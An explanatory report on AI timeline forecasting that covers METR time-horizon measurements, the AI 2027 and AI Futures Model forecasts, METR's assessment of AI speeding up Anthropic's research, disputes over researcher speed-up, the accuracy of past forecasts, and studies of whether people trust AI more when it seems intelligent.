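In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) drops the assumption that every doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour, so some of the rapid growth between them fell within this easier range. Forecasts that extend the trend from that period may overestimate future progress.

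### How METR ran out of hard tasks

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails. By early 2026 METR had too few. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Its February progress report (METR, 2026) described even the expanded set as "nearly saturated".

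In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do, according to METR (2026). But the testers saw that Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions and that it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

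Longer tasks are slow to add, since timing one person on a one-month task takes a month. METR released a new version on 20 November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

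### Does a horizon apply to ordinary work?

The time horizon method does not correct for the gap between test scores and general ability. METR's tasks are nearly all software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. An earlier version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found much lower performance on "messier" tasks. The human completion times come from people new to the project, who are slower than colleagues who know it well. METR acknowledges all this and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across paid work.

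Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons based on METR's data with the lengths of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

If that ratio stayed constant, it would delay the forecasts by about 22 months without changing the trend, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at 131 days each. But Naam argues that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. A growing ratio would be a bigger problem for the forecasts, because real-world horizons would then take longer to double than METR's chart suggests.

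The comparison has two weaknesses. The METR-based horizons are estimates from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because METR couldn't measure such long horizons directly. OpenAI's figures also depend on which tasks its researchers choose to delegate. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but only a very large error would eliminate the gap.

### Benchmarks and gaps

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came with a forecast that tried to estimate the gap piece by piece. The forecast was for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding work of an AI company's best engineers, but much faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. One of its methods, called "benchmarks and gaps", begins with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of seven open-ended machine learning problems. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best human scores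 on it. They then estimated how long AI would need to overcome seven remaining differences between the benchmark and the job:

| Gap | What AI would still have to manage |
|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take people much longer |
| Engineering complexity | Large, tangled bodies of code |
| Feedback loops | Work without quick, clear signs of success |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that affect each other |
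| Specialisation | Skills particular to building leading AI models |
| Cost and speed | Doing all this fast and cheaply |
| Other | Anything the forecasters hadn't thought of |

Each estimate covers the extra time needed after the earlier gaps are closed, so the estimates can be added together. As an invented example, suppose AI matches the best RE-Bench scores in mid-2026, and closing the gaps takes 15, 3, 6, 2, 2, 6 and 6 months at today's pace. The total is 40 months, which gives a date in late 2029. But AI would also speed up AI research along the way. If research went 1.5 times as fast on average, the 40 months would shrink to about 27, and the date would move to autumn 2028.

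The forecasters gave a range for each quantity. A computer drew one value from each range, added the values up, and repeated this thousands of times to produce a probability distribution for the date. The spread of that distribution depends on how correlated the errors are. If each of the seven gaps has a standard deviation of 5 months and the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of about 13 months. If a forecaster who is too optimistic about one gap is equally optimistic about all of them, the total has a standard deviation of 35 months.

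In June 2025 titotal, a physicist who blogs under that name, published a long critique. One complaint was that the forecasters had fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, which requires a ceiling, when the early scores didn't show where the ceiling was. Another was that they had guessed the lengths of most gaps, so running thousands of simulations made the result look better supported than it was.

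The most damaging complaint was about the time horizon. Many of the simulations assumed "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the next takes 4.5, then 4.05, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 5/0.1 = 50 months. The horizon becomes infinite after 50 months whether it starts at 15 seconds or 15 hours, so the starting horizon, the most important measurement in the forecast, hardly affects the answer. titotal also argued that the curve fitted past data badly.

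The forecasters acknowledged some of the errors titotal had found and changed their model, but they defended superexponential growth. They argued that an AI that can do everything a person can would have no finite time horizon, so growth has to speed up at some point. They also argued that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year one.

This is a good argument that growth will speed up eventually, but it doesn't show when. The early evidence went against them. A commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the superexponential line in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 had managed only 25 minutes that August. At the end of the year the best 50% horizon was only about five hours, which suggests an 80% horizon of about one hour, since 80% horizons are usually around a fifth as long.

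The forecast's dates have held up better than its mathematics. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the pace in its scenario. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had predicted a superhuman coder in 2030 rather than the model's December 2028, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Forecasters who used the same method and the same list of gaps still disagreed by years. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

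### The AI Futures Model

Around the start of 2026 the group replaced this approach with the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI development that includes computing power, human researchers and the help they get from AI. It forecasts a series of milestones:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
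| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would prefer this AI, working alone, to a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

TED-AI is what the group means by AGI. The other two milestones are only about building AI, and they matter because reaching them would speed up everything after them.

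At first the model used METR's time horizon to estimate how much AI would have to improve to reach AC. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that this approach had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend will be, and the forecast dates depend heavily on that.

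They now give the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

time to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The part above 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028. The other rows show what happens when one of the inputs changes to a different figure from the same post:

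| Change to the inputs | Date for AC |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now is 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift at AC is 32 | September 2028 |

The present uplift matters most here, but the evidence for its size is poor. The figure of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's employees, who may well overestimate how much their own product helps them. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study in which some participants had to work without AI. METR thinks the study was biased downward because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgement between those figures.

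Experiments could give forecasters more solid data to extrapolate than surveys do. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned researchers either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, and it didn't measure how much faster researchers work with either model than without AI. Repeating it with each new model would still give forecasters a trend to extrapolate.

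The AI Futures Project also uses revenue to forecast dates. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which currently rises by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it reaches AC and extend the curve to that level. If revenue had to grow a hundredfold, for example, that would take two years at the current pace. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. The forecasters also expect growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At sixfold, the same increase would take more than two and a half years.

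Uplift and revenue reflect the gap between test scores and practical usefulness much better than time horizons do. If a model scores very well on tests but its code needs constant repair, engineers won't get much faster and customers won't pay much more. But both measures also depend on things other than the model's ability, such as how quickly people learn to use the tools.

All three methods gave similar dates for AC, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views, and that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before choosing some of the inputs.

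### After coding is automated

After AC, the model simulates a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research that produces better AI. The later milestones therefore depend on quantities that are even harder to measure, such as "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments.

In November 2026 METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress substantially. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) kept their model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match that estimate. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. The new dates therefore come from a small and unusual set of simulations, and the forecasters say they don't yet know why the model was wrong. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave somewhat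 later dates for SAR.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to how the model gets from SAR to TED-AI. In the model, this step is one more problem for AI researchers to solve, so anything that speeds up AI research also brings TED-AI closer. But an AI that is superb at AI research might still need data from medicine, law or management that it can't produce by itself. Evidence from inside an AI company can't settle whether it would, because that evidence is all about AI research.

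### Choosing the level that counts

Each of these methods needs someone to decide what measured level would count as the real milestone, and trend data cannot determine that level. In April 2026, for example, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon required for AC from three years to one because of "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". At Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months, this change brings AC about six months closer. Kokotajlo's forecast moved by about 18 months in that update, so this one judgement could account for roughly a third of the shift.

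*METR Time Horizons* similarly guesses that AI with a six-month horizon would be enough to roughly double the speed of research at AI companies. It projected that horizon for early 2028 if the fast trend continued. More than a year before that date, METR estimated that Anthropic was already progressing at about twice its historical rate. Horizons may have grown faster than expected, or companies may need much less than a six-month horizon to get that speedup.

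Uplift makes the choice easier, because making engineers 20 times faster sounds much closer to replacing them than passing a test does. But a commenter on the August post asked why any speed-up, however large, should mean that a company could fire its programmers. If AI does 95% of the coding instantly and people do the other 5%, the work takes a twentieth of the time, an uplift of 20, but the company still can't finish anything without its engineers. The same is true at 97%, where the uplift is about 33. The full AI Futures Model assumes that AI will eventually do every coding task, because its authors find it unrealistic that people would always be better at some of them, but how long the last few per cent will take is still a guess.

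## When do forecasters expect human-level AI, and why do they disagree?

In November 2026, one group of forecasters gave human-level AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. Five months earlier, the median forecast from a large panel was 2050. Some of this gap comes from different definitions, and some from evidence that appeared between the two forecasts. The rest comes from disagreement about how much AI is speeding up its own development, and whether that will soon make it good at everything else.

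### The forecasts

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although they want companies to do so. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks their dates are somewhat too early and also reports the views of others, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The panel's latest forecast of when AGI will arrive was made in June 2026 and appears in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its next two rounds covered AI's risks and benefits instead.

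An older survey is useful for comparison. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would overtake human workers.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Bar | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | SAR: a company would prefer this AI alone to the best human AI researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI: at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
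| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| LEAP | June 2026 | A demanding definition of AGI | Median of 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues' survey | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Median of 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues' survey | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Median of 2116 |

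The last two rows show how much the wording of a question can matter. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Yet the researchers' median date for occupations was 69 years later than for tasks. Grace and colleagues assigned the two questions at random, so a difference between the groups can't explain this. People probably imagine something different when they hear "every occupation", such as a world with no human surgeons or judges. By comparison, the median for all tasks moved only 14 years, from 2061 to 2047, between survey results published in 2018 and the 2023 survey, according to Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timeline*.

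Differences in definition explain less of the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. Their forecasts are more than 20 years apart, even though LEAP's definition and the AI Futures Project's, TED-AI, are both demanding.

The two groups also differ in membership. The AI Futures Project is a small team that works on these forecasts together. At the time of its second survey in 2025, LEAP had 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy think tank staff, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Economists know of many technologies that took decades to change the economy. People who choose to forecast AI full time are more likely to have believed from the start that human-level AI would arrive soon.

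*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in LEAP members' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. So even if the median forecast is 2050, many of the experts may think AGI by 2035 is quite possible.

The panel also answered in June, before AI solved several famous mathematical problems and before METR published its study of Anthropic. That study changed more forecasts than any other evidence in 2026.

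### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing, AI use and benchmark scores, including the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

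Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted about equally well.

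The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR gives two possible reasons. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the 1.4 is misleading. Because the index consists of benchmark scores, many of them close to the maximum, even a clear doubling of its growth rate would not show that general ability is growing twice as fast.

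METR then guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Progress across the industry had also sped up before AI could do much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

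Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including details of possible bottlenecks. The company said the removed material could help other developers speed up. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety research and capabilities work. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

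The redactions make METR's conclusions hard to check, but they don't give much reason to think the conclusions are too high. METR disclosed where it had relied on hidden evidence, and Anthropic's private estimate in August was just under 2, according to Brinsa. The public evidence alone would support a weaker claim, that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks has probably sped up by between a little and a factor of three.

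### Why the assessment shortened forecasts

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that, before METR's report, one could see the released models as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. The scores of unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more likely. Even specialists had expected slower progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

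Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling also implies that AI is making individual researchers much more than twice as fast. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose progress used to be 1 unit a year, with half coming from each source. If progress doubles to 2 units and computing power still supplies 0.5, better methods must supply 1.5, three times the old rate. If better methods used to supply two-thirds of the progress, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

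Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of better methods = constant × √labour × √computing power for experiments

Doubling the rate without more computing power for experiments takes 4 times (2²) as much effective labour, and tripling it takes 9 times as much. Easy discoveries also run out faster when research speeds up, so sustaining the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much as people would supply without AI. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra notes that this fits the estimate well, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

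If AI already speeds up researchers that much, each better model should speed them up further. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. (In multiplicative terms, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) That would put the company five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Before the report, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, a 50% chance that SAR would arrive before 2029. The group's simpler extrapolations now give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and its full model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup.

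In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI is already better at this research, and improving faster, than Davidson had thought. Davidson considers it only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

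All of these updates also depend on a short trend, and extrapolating from one can go badly wrong. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives the example of Anthropic's revenue, which grew so fast in the first half of 2026 that it would equal world GDP in early 2028 if the trend continued. The benchmark data is a better basis for a forecast than that, but it covers only a year.

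### Does faster AI research lead to human-level AI?

The economist Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then had second thoughts and argued on 22 November that people were changing their views too quickly.

One objection is that evidence about AI research can't show whether AI will then get the data it needs to master medicine, law or management. People with long timelines usually doubt that it will, so Tadepalli sees no reason for METR's findings to change their minds.

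The usual reply is that an AI better than any human researcher could find ways around the shortage of data. Mowshowitz expects SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI, because companies can use it to build better systems. Those systems might learn a job from far fewer examples. Models tested on ARC-AGI-3 learned simple games in fewer moves than people needed, which gives this some support.

But some information, such as whether a business strategy worked, arrives slowly no matter how clever the researcher is. The most a better AI could do is learn from less of it than today's models need. Lifland and colleagues' own forecast reflects some of this uncertainty, since they expect SAR in 2027 but give TED-AI only a 35–65% chance by the end of that year.

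Tadepalli's objection is therefore much stronger against the TED-AI forecast than against the SAR forecast. If the objection is right, AI could run AI research for several years and still be unable to replace a good hospital manager.

### Computing power for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the computing power researchers use for experiments, which Tadepalli thinks probably did grow faster than before. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and a sensible company will give them more chips for those tests.

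To see how much this matters, Tadepalli uses a model from Greenblatt, which is similar to Cotra's:

rate of better methods = constant × labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

Suppose a company needs to improve its methods 2.5 times as fast. If computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, AI has to multiply effective labour by 5.3. If that computing power doubles relative to the trend, the doubling alone speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, and AI only has to multiply labour by 3. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses this reasoning to attribute less than half of the acceleration to AI's direct help.

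There are two good replies. First, Davidson writes that growth in computing power has not accelerated. If so, Anthropic could have put more computing power into experiments only by taking it from other uses, and the redactions prevent outsiders from checking whether it did. Second, even if experiments did grow, AI still deserves the credit if Anthropic bought or moved the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive.

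The cause still affects what happens next. A company that spends 40% of its computing power on experiments can double that share only once. AI's contribution to labour has no such limit, and could grow with each new model. If most of the past year's gain came from shifting chips to research, progress may slow again when there are no more to shift.

Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose public models caught up with its rivals' in autumn 2026. DeepMind's reported research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like what METR described at Anthropic. If AI help had already become decisive, a company with less of it should have fallen further behind. But Tadepalli acknowledges that DeepMind may still trail on internal models, so this is weak evidence.

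### How much faster are the researchers?

The remaining dispute is over whether AI makes researchers many times faster. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt defines a speed-up of 4 to mean that a company would be equally happy with its AI, or with no AI and technical staff who do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Anthropic suggested a figure of 4 for an earlier model, but Greenblatt thought that very unlikely.

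Tadepalli had used a speed-up of 7 to account for METR's results, but then worked out what it implied. According to the model, a company with a speed-up of 7 would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. The same formulas give the other rows here, if one assumes that doubling everyone's speed is worth as much as quadrupling their number:

| Speed-up from AI | Researchers a company would give up to keep it | Computing power for experiments it would give up |
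|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 41% | 27% |
| 2 | 75% | 57% |
| 4 | 94% | 82% |
| 7 | 98% | 91% |
| 12 | 99% | 95% |

OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount or computing power they would give up to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 40% of the headcount or 30% of the computing power. Both answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Tadepalli calculates that this would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

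The comparison between 1.3 and 7 is not quite fair, because OpenAI's question measures only the improvement since GPT-5.2, which was already a useful coding assistant when it came out in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, the total speed-up would be 1.5 × 1.3, or about 2. But the later starting point explains only a little of the gap, because METR compared Anthropic's current pace with the period up to October 2025. OpenAI's question therefore leaves out only about two months of the improvement that METR was trying to explain, though programmers noticed a big jump in coding agents during those months.

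The extreme rows of the table are also less reliable than they look. A simple formula may describe a company that loses a third of its researchers, but a company that loses 98% would also lose most of the people who know how its systems work. The absurd result of firing almost everyone could therefore come from a fault in the formula, in which case it wouldn't be evidence against a speed-up of 7.

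Another way to estimate the speed-up is to measure output. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive. The estimate assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which may well be false. Others at METR disagree with the analysis.

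There is good reason to distrust what people say about their own speed. In early 2025, open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI (METR, 2026). A later experiment, which METR thinks was biased downward, suggested that the same developers had become faster with AI. In METR's spring 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value (METR, 2026). People may use the time they save on extra work that matters less. For example, an Anthropic researcher who now tests ten ideas a week instead of one may still find only two or three good ones.

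The true speed-up at Anthropic is therefore probably well below 12, and could be above 1.3. But sceptics also have to explain why progress sped up. Davidson points out that the less of the acceleration they attribute to AI labour, the more they have to believe that AI progress is easier than people thought, which is also a reason to expect human-level AI soon. To avoid both conclusions, they have to argue that the acceleration is smaller than METR believes, which is still possible because public estimates go as low as 1.1.

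### How past forecasts turned out

Over the past two years, forecasters have underestimated AI progress far more often than they have overestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions from superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself against 18 months of progress.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
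| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
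| GDP and employment | No large effects yet (most forecasters) | No large effects yet |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster did even worse. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, but only slightly. What they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

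The table suggests that people underestimated test scores much more than effects in the world, but part of that difference comes from how benchmarks work. Scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. On the example benchmark used earlier to explain Epoch's index, a model 10 index points below the benchmark's difficulty level scores 27%, and one 10 points above it scores 73%. At the current rate of about 15 index points a year, gaining those 20 points takes 16 months. A forecaster whose only mistake was expecting this progress 16 months too late would underestimate the score by 46 percentage points.

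It is fairer to compare how early each result came. FrontierMath scores reached the level Todd forecast more than three years early, while revenue passed the superforecasters' figure about five months early. The pattern still holds, but forecasters also underestimated revenue, which is a real-world effect. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

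The forecasts about GDP and jobs were correct but easy to make. A forecaster who thought AI was useless and one who thought it would take over most jobs in 2029 could both have predicted no large effects by 2026. The accuracy of these forecasts is therefore little evidence of who is right about the next few years.

The worst forecasts were about solving open problems in mathematics, not about test scores. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of them, followed in November.

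LEAP's experts did better in 2025, when the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spreading that chance evenly over the roughly 15 years to 2040 gives only about 4% by September 2026. Todd's estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea, but in mathematics the gap was small.

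The forecasts were least accurate on work that is easy to check, both benchmarks and real unsolved problems. They were much more accurate on the economy, which also depends on messier work and on how quickly companies change. This record supports the early dates for SAR more than the early dates for TED-AI, because much of AI research gives quick, measurable results, unlike many other jobs.

Anthropic made one of the boldest predictions, that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance, using a definition Greenblatt wrote so that people could tell whether the prediction had come true.

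## Do people trust AI more when it seems more intelligent?

People follow an AI's advice more often when they think it is intelligent. But a system can seem capable because its answers are long and confidently worded, which is weak evidence that they are right. People also expect an AI that succeeds at one task to succeed at others. Yet they sometimes reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

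### Seeming intelligent and seeming conscious

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) compares what people believe about ChatGPT with what they do when it disagrees with them. In the summer of 2024, 410 American adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice that they thought came from ChatGPT but that actually came from earlier participants, and they could then change their answer. The advice was right 62% of the time, about as often as the people receiving it.

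The participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten mental states related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and ten related to feelings, such as fear and happiness. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for feelings.

When the advice contradicted their answer, people switched 58% of the time, and those who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent switched more often. Among people who thought it had almost no feelings, those who rated its intelligence 25 points (one standard deviation) higher switched about 8 percentage points more often. People who attributed more feelings to it switched slightly less often.

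About 57% of participants allowed some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious, but those who rated it as more conscious didn't follow its advice more. If anything, they followed it slightly less. They did say they trusted ChatGPT more in general (a correlation of 0.25), so surveys that only measure stated trust can be misleading.

The 58% switching rate isn't evidence of overtrust. Each question had two options, so whenever a person and the advice disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Since both were equally accurate overall, switching was about as likely to help as to hurt, and people's accuracy barely changed, from 62.7% to 63.1%. The study also can't show that people trust ChatGPT because it seems intelligent, since they may call it intelligent because they already trust it.

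### A human-like manner

*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites earlier findings that people automatically expect human-like interfaces to be better at tasks suited to human intelligence. Colombatto and colleagues note that other researchers found people trust self-driving cars more when the cars have a name, a gender and a voice, though none of these affects how well a car drives.

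For language models, the effect on behaviour seems to be small. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three short videos or none. The videos presented language models as machines that predict the next word, as useful tools, or as companions. People who saw the companion video rated the models' mental capacities at 2.76 on a seven-point scale, while everyone else rated them at 2.40.

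In a second experiment, 604 people watched the same videos and then answered factual questions with help from an invented system called Theta, whose answers were sometimes wrong or inconsistent. The companion video again raised people's opinion of the models' mental capacities, but it didn't change how much they relied on Theta overall. The only difference was that people who had seen the machine video relied on Theta less when its answers were inconsistent.

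Both this experiment and the population quiz used factual questions. A system that seems caring might have more influence over someone asking whether to leave their husband.

### Confident wording and longer answers

Walter Quattrociocchi, who disputes that AGI has arrived, argues in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* that people are primed to trust fluent text and so mistake plausible answers for true ones. His article doesn't measure trust, but Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured it in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

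In one study, 301 people saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they had to judge mainly from the model's explanation. On the multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

The choice of questions probably exaggerated this overestimate. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50 to 63% right. Someone used to a chatbot that is right more often than that would guess too high.

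A better measure of judgement is whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. If you pick one right and one wrong answer at random, a person who is guessing will have rated the right one higher half the time. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants rated the right one higher 59 to 60% of the time. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers were higher for the right one 75 to 78% of the time, but users don't normally see those probabilities.

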